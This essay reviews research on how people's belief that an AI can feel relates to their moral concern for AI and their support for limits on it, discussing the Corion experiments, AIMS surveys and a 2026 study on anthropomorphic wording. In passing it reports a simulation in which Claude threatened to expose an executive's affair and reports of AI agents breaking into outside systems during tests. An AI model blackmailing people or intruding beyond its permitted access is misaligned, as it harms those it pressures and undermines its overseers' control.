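In psychology, ambivalence means holding favourable and unfavourable attitudes to the same thing at once. Both ambivalence and indifference can put a person in the middle of a scale from "dislike" to "like". A nurse who is grateful for a diagnostic program but afraid that it will replace her might choose the midpoint, and so might a colleague who has never thought about it. Researchers can distinguish ambivalence from indifference only by asking about favourable and unfavourable attitudes separately.

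In the Corion paper, Pauketat and colleagues cite evidence that people have ambivalent attitudes towards robots they see as having minds. They summarise 2021 work by Dang and Liu as finding more ambivalence among Americans than among Chinese participants. If so, a mixture of sympathy and wariness may be more common in the American samples behind most of this evidence than elsewhere.

The 2021 survey of 300 people contains a more direct, unintended sign of ambivalence. It used six statements to measure willingness to campaign for AI rights. Three were about supporting AI, such as by joining an online campaign against discrimination. The other three were about opposing it, such as by signing a petition to protect people from harmful behaviour by AIs. The researchers expected people who supported AI rights to refuse such a petition, so they reversed the scores on the three opposing statements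 before combining all six.

The three reverse-scored statements correlated negatively with the others, which implies that people who were more willing to campaign for AIs were also more willing to act to protect humans from them. Pauketat and Anthis dropped these statements, as their registered plan required for items that didn't fit, and suggested that the mixed wording had confused people.

People can consistently want both to protect AI and to be cautious about it, just as someone can object to a neighbour beating his dog and still think the dog should be kept on a lead. Some participants may instead have been confused, or may be inclined to sign petitions whatever the cause. The survey could not distinguish these explanations, and its sample of 283 Prolific users is too small to settle the matter. Still, participants did not treat protecting AI and protecting people from AI as opposites,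 although the researchers had.

Perceived danger is much more clearly related to support for restrictions. Pauketat and colleagues cite Bullock and colleagues (2025) and earlier AIMS results as showing that people who see more risk in AI are more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced forms of it. A person's view of how dangerous AI is predicts their support for a ban better than their view of whether it can feel.

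### What else could produce these correlations

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Most AIMS items on protection and caution ask for agreement, so these people score high on both, which pushes the correlation upwards. This tendency cannot explain the negative relationship between the two clusters, and may make it look weaker than it is. But it could explain the petition result, and it probably exaggerates the correlation between threat and caution. It should matter less for mind perception, which participants rated on a slider from "not at all" to "very much".

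Political differences, by contrast, would on their own make cautious people look less concerned for AI. In the combined AIMS data, conservatives were somewhat more cautious than liberals and perceived more threat (r = .17 for each), and they were less likely to expect a need for AI rights advocacy (r = −.14). The effect is small, since holding politics fixed changes the correlation between caution and expected advocacy only from −.14 to about −.12.

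Age may work in a similar way. In the 2021 survey, willingness to campaign for AI rights averaged 2.96 out of 7 among people aged 18 to 25 and 1.67 among those aged 58 to 76, although the older group had only 22 members. If older people are also more cautious about AI, some of the apparent trade-off is a difference between generations. Religion could matter too. Non-religious people in the combined AIMS data were slightly more likely to expect both cruelty to AIs and a need for advocacy. In the 2023 supplement, religion, age, gender, politics, and exposure to stories and information about AI were the five characteristics that each predicted at least five of the eight attitude indices.

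Science fiction may affect both the desire to protect AI and caution about it. People who identified strongly as fans gave AIs more moral consideration in the 2021 survey, and in the 2023 supplement they trusted AI more and were more supportive of a bill of rights for it. Yet people who thought that reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk from AI, while also feeling more positive about it and trusting it more. Someone who has watched many films about both lovable androids and murderous computers could easily conclude that a sentient machine would deserve kindness but should not be built.

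## How far survey descriptions stand in for beliefs about real AI systems

Most of the experiments asked people to react to an AI they knew was imaginary. Their answers apply to ChatGPT or a companion app only if reading that a fictional machine feels pleasure affects people in much the same way as coming to believe that a real one does. That is a large assumption, because someone reading a story has no evidence to weigh and loses nothing by accepting what it says.

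### Premises and beliefs

The Corion text presented the assistant's feelings as a fact that readers could not check or dispute. Users of real chatbots get no such assurance, and the chatbots often deny having feelings when asked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, said in March 2026 that it was not conscious and had no feelings, and Comșa found similar answers from many other current systems. Developers probably trained the systems to answer this way, so their denials are weak evidence about what an AI experiences, but they may still influence what users believe.

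Some users believe that AI has feelings. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, several people have taken extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a language model, which suggests that many users may mean it literally when they talk about an AI's mind. Others may have only a vague sense that someone is there, which is hard to reproduce in a vignette.

Most people attribute far less feeling to real systems than readers attributed to the sentient Corion. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed 410 US adults about ChatGPT in July and August 2024. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated it 59 on average for abilities such as reasoning and memory, but only 12 for happiness, fear and other feelings. Readers gave the sentient Corion an average of 69 for sentience. In *Robots, Chatbots,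 Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 AIs, including ChatGPT and a robot vacuum cleaner, on whether others could treat them rightly or wrongly. Every AI scored higher than a rock and lower than an ant.

Conversation seems to change these beliefs only a little. In the game where GPT-4 pleaded for mercy, players' ratings of its capacity to suffer rose by less than 6 points out of 100. The two Corion descriptions in Experiment 2 produced sentience ratings 63 points apart. Across the experiments, sentience raised Moral Treatment by about 0.31 standard deviations. If moral concern rises in proportion to perceived feeling, a conversation like the one with GPT-4 would raise it by about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

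The effect on behaviour may not be proportional to the change in belief, though. Accepting a premise about Corion is easy, whereas someone whose sentience rating for the chatbot on her own phone rises from 10 to 15 has changed her mind about a real system. That smaller change might affect her behaviour more.

Making the AI more lifelike doesn't remove the difficulty. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) recruited 600 people through Prolific and used a video of a photorealistic talking avatar, but its scenario still described the robots as able to do everything humans can do, so participants were still responding to a premise they had been given.

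### The missing neutral description

Because the Corion experiments had no neutral description, the difference between their groups could have come from the claim that Corion feels, the denial or both:

sentient − not sentient = (sentient − neutral) + (neutral − not sentient)

The experiments compared sentient and non-sentient descriptions but had no neutral group. Ratings of ChatGPT give a rough idea of where one might have fallen. Colombatto and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT 12 on average for feelings and 22 for consciousness. In comparison, the sentience ratings for Corion were 6 when it was described as non-sentient and 69 when it was described as sentient. On those figures, people's ordinary view of AI lies between a tenth and a quarter of the way from the non-sentient rating to the sentient one. If moral concern follows perceived feeling, most of the effect on moral consideration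 came from the claim that Corion could feel.

This is only a rough guide because the questions and the machines differed. Besides lowering the ratings, the denial may have settled the matter for readers who had been unsure whether AI can feel.

Experiment 4 had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether news of a sentient AI would make the public more cautious than it is now. People who read about a sentient Corion were no more or less in favour of bans than the other participants, so adding feelings to the description made no detectable difference to caution. That could mean that neither description changed anyone's view, or that both changed it by the same amount. For example, reading about a hard-working office assistant might reassure people about AI whether or not the assistant has feelings.

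### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just read that Corion feels pleasure, and then that its boss made it work overtime, may suspect that she is supposed to say AIs deserve respect. Saying so requires nothing further of her and makes her look kind. She is much less likely to guess that the researchers expect her to support a ban on robot-human hybrids. Demand effects could therefore raise moral consideration without changing caution, which is close to what happened in Experiment 4.

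The design gives some protection against this, because each participant read about only one version of Corion and so couldn't see what the researchers were varying. The effect on Moral Treatment was smaller in Experiment 4, which dropped the label "sentience" (0.28 against 0.41). That would be expected if the label had been a hint, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the effect remained clear.

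Other readers may have stopped taking the text seriously. In Experiment 4, 43 people who read about a sentient Corion failed the attention check, compared with 23 of the others. The paper prints a much larger number for one group, but its totals show this is a misprint. Excluding more people from one group can bias a comparison. Here the extra exclusions were less than 3% of the group, so even if those people cared far less about AI than everyone else, keeping them would have reduced the effect by only about 0.03.

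### From one assistant to a global ban

Readers can probably extend moral consideration from Corion to all AI more easily than they can extend caution. A reader who decides it would be wrong to hurt Corion can apply the same reasoning to any other machine that feels. To support a global ban, she also has to believe that governments could enforce it, that the benefits would justify the losses, and that one machine's feelings are a reason to stop a whole field of research.

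Pauketat and colleagues accept that people's ideas about one AI's capacities may have little effect on the policies they prefer. They also cite Araujo and colleagues (2020), who found that people trusted automated decisions more in a specific field, such as justice or public health, than when they thought about "AI" in general. People may therefore feel warmly towards a particular assistant but remain wary of AI in general.

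### Human-like wording in articles about real AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about real rather than imaginary AI systems and varied how human the wording made those systems seem. Critics worry that such anthropomorphic language misleads the public about AI.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers used Prolific to collect 900 responses from people in the US without a computer science background. They kept the 815 from participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Each participant read seven or eight pages of extracts from three published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

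For each technology, the researchers wrote a human-like version and a plain one with the same content. The two versions used different verbs and presented the AI either as acting by itself or as a tool that people use. For instance, participants read in the human-like version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

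Another group of 97 people read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI, including an account of a simulation in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. This group was there to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

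Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more probable if the effect exists than if it does not. By a common convention, a value above 3 is evidence for an effect, a value below a third is evidence against one, and anything between is inconclusive. The method is useful here because you cannot tell from a p value above .05 whether the data are evidence against an effect or are simply inconclusive.

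With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, safety testing and AI's impact on society. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do. For the language-model articles alone, the result on loss of control was also inconclusive, so the study doesn't rule out that human-like wording affects fear of language models, the kind of AI people are most likely to see as having a mind.

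The articles on danger did lead participants to think AI was worse for society than they had thought before (Bayes factor about 147,000), and participants also had less confidence in safety testing after reading them (Bayes factor about 37). The first result is more secure because the question was the same in both surveys. The questions about safety testing changed between surveys, which may explain some of the drop in confidence.

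The same problem affects the questions about loss of control. Participants first judged mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI, and afterwards judged stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were stronger, so comparing the groups is more informative than looking at the change within any one group.

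| What participants read | Change in average agreement about loss of control |
|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 |
| The dangers of AI | −0.14 |

Agreement fell least among people who read about danger. The technology described mattered more than the wording. Agreement fell by about 0.37 points less after articles on language models than after articles on recommendation systems. Human-like wording made a difference of 0.12 points for language models and 0.06 points in the opposite direction for recommendation systems. These comparisons are calculated from the published averages and have not been tested for significance.

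A simple explanation for the gap between technologies is that one of the language-model articles was about how poorly researchers understand these models, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. Participants seem to have been thinking of the system they had just read about when they answered questions about AI in general. That makes it less likely that Corion failed to affect caution merely because the questions covered all AI.

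### What the wording experiment can say about sentience

Hou and colleagues measured perceived threat from AI and confidence in one safeguard, testing. Both are relevant to caution because people who fear losing control of AI, or who doubt that testing can make it safe, have a reason to want limits on it. But the researchers didn't ask about bans or slowdowns. They also didn't ask how people should treat AI, so their results have no bearing on moral consideration.

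Human-like wording is also much weaker than a claim of sentience. Verbs such as "think" and "decide" suggest agency more than feeling, and people have long said that a slow computer is "thinking" without believing it could suffer. The Corion text did not have this ambiguity.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not ask whether participants thought the systems had minds. The human-like wording may have made people see more mind in AI without making them more afraid. It may also have had no effect on how much mind they saw, in which case the study provides no evidence about the effects of such a belief.

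Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading an article, and a language model counted the human-like phrases they used. For the language-model articles, there was strong evidence that the human-like version did not increase these phrases more than the plain version did. This suggests that the wording had little influence on how people thought about AI, so the study is a weak test of attributed sentience.

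But people who read about danger used more human-like phrases afterwards. Stories of an AI that blackmails someone may make it seem more like a person with motives. If so, the same story could increase both alarm and the impression of a mind, without either causing the other.

### What people do when their choices count

Participants' actions sometimes contradict what they say about AI. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants about ChatGPT's mind and also gave each of them 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy. When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

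People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT were no more likely to take its advice, and perhaps slightly less likely (r = −.10). Those who attributed more intelligence to it took more of its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it took slightly less. The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT also said they trusted it more in general (r = .25). If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that seeing a mind in AI makes people more willing to follow it.

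These are correlations, and declining advice about the population of Colombia is very different from wanting limits on AI development. The pattern might also reverse for advice about a divorce, where a capacity for feeling could seem useful. Nearly all the evidence on protection and caution consists of stated attitudes, which may be just as poor a guide to what people would do.

In the same study, ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness rose by 4.5 points for each step up an eight-step scale of how often people used companion apps such as Replika. The ratings had no clear relationship with use of ordinary chatbots once companion app use was taken into account. At least half the participants had never used a companion app. People who sincerely believe AI has feelings may therefore be a small and unusual group, and the average reader of a vignette may not represent them well.

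The GPT-4 game comes closer to testing whether people protect an AI. Caviola reports that people gave up money to avoid harming the AI even though they did not see it as sentient. They may have disliked acting cruelly, wanted to look good to the researchers, or thought that avoiding a small chance of suffering was worth a small payment. Protective behaviour towards an AI is therefore not a reliable sign that someone sees it as sentient.

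A better experiment would combine these methods. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk with a real chatbot that either expresses feelings, denies having them or never mentions them. Participants could then divide part of their payment between themselves, a charity for AI welfare and a campaign to slow AI development. The last group would provide a neutral comparison, and participants would have to give up money to act on either protectiveness or caution.

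### Who took part, who asked and when

Most of these experiments used Americans recruited online, and findings from other countries may differ. Comșa describes a small Korean study by Kang and colleagues (2026), in which participants read conversation samples and judged how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. Chatbots that reflected on their own thinking or showed emotion seemed more conscious, while those that displayed more knowledge seemed less so. If that holds elsewhere, the systems people fear for their abilities may not be the ones they think can feel, whereas Corion was a capable assistant with rich emotions.

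Three of the Corion paper's four authors are affiliated with the Sentience Institute, which also runs the AIMS survey and has an interest in the moral status of AI. There is little sign that this distorted the results, since the researchers registered their predictions, published their data and reported findings that contradicted their expectations. The institute's interests are more likely to have influenced which questions they asked. A group concerned mainly with public safety might have measured caution with questions about licences, testing or limits on computing power. Hou's and Colombatto's teams work elsewhere, but they studied different outcomes and so did not check the Corion results.

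The evidence may also become outdated quickly. Caviola warns against extrapolating too far from current surveys, because attitudes to sentient AI may still be easy to change. He expects differences between groups, such as political groups, to be more stable than the overall percentages.

Hou and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2026, before reports that summer that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Those incidents involved AI acting on its own, not AI having feelings. They may have made people more cautious in general without changing how much attributed sentience matters. Or they may have made it easier to imagine an AI acting on its feelings. If so, a repeat of Experiment 2 today could find more fear of a sentient Corion than the original did.
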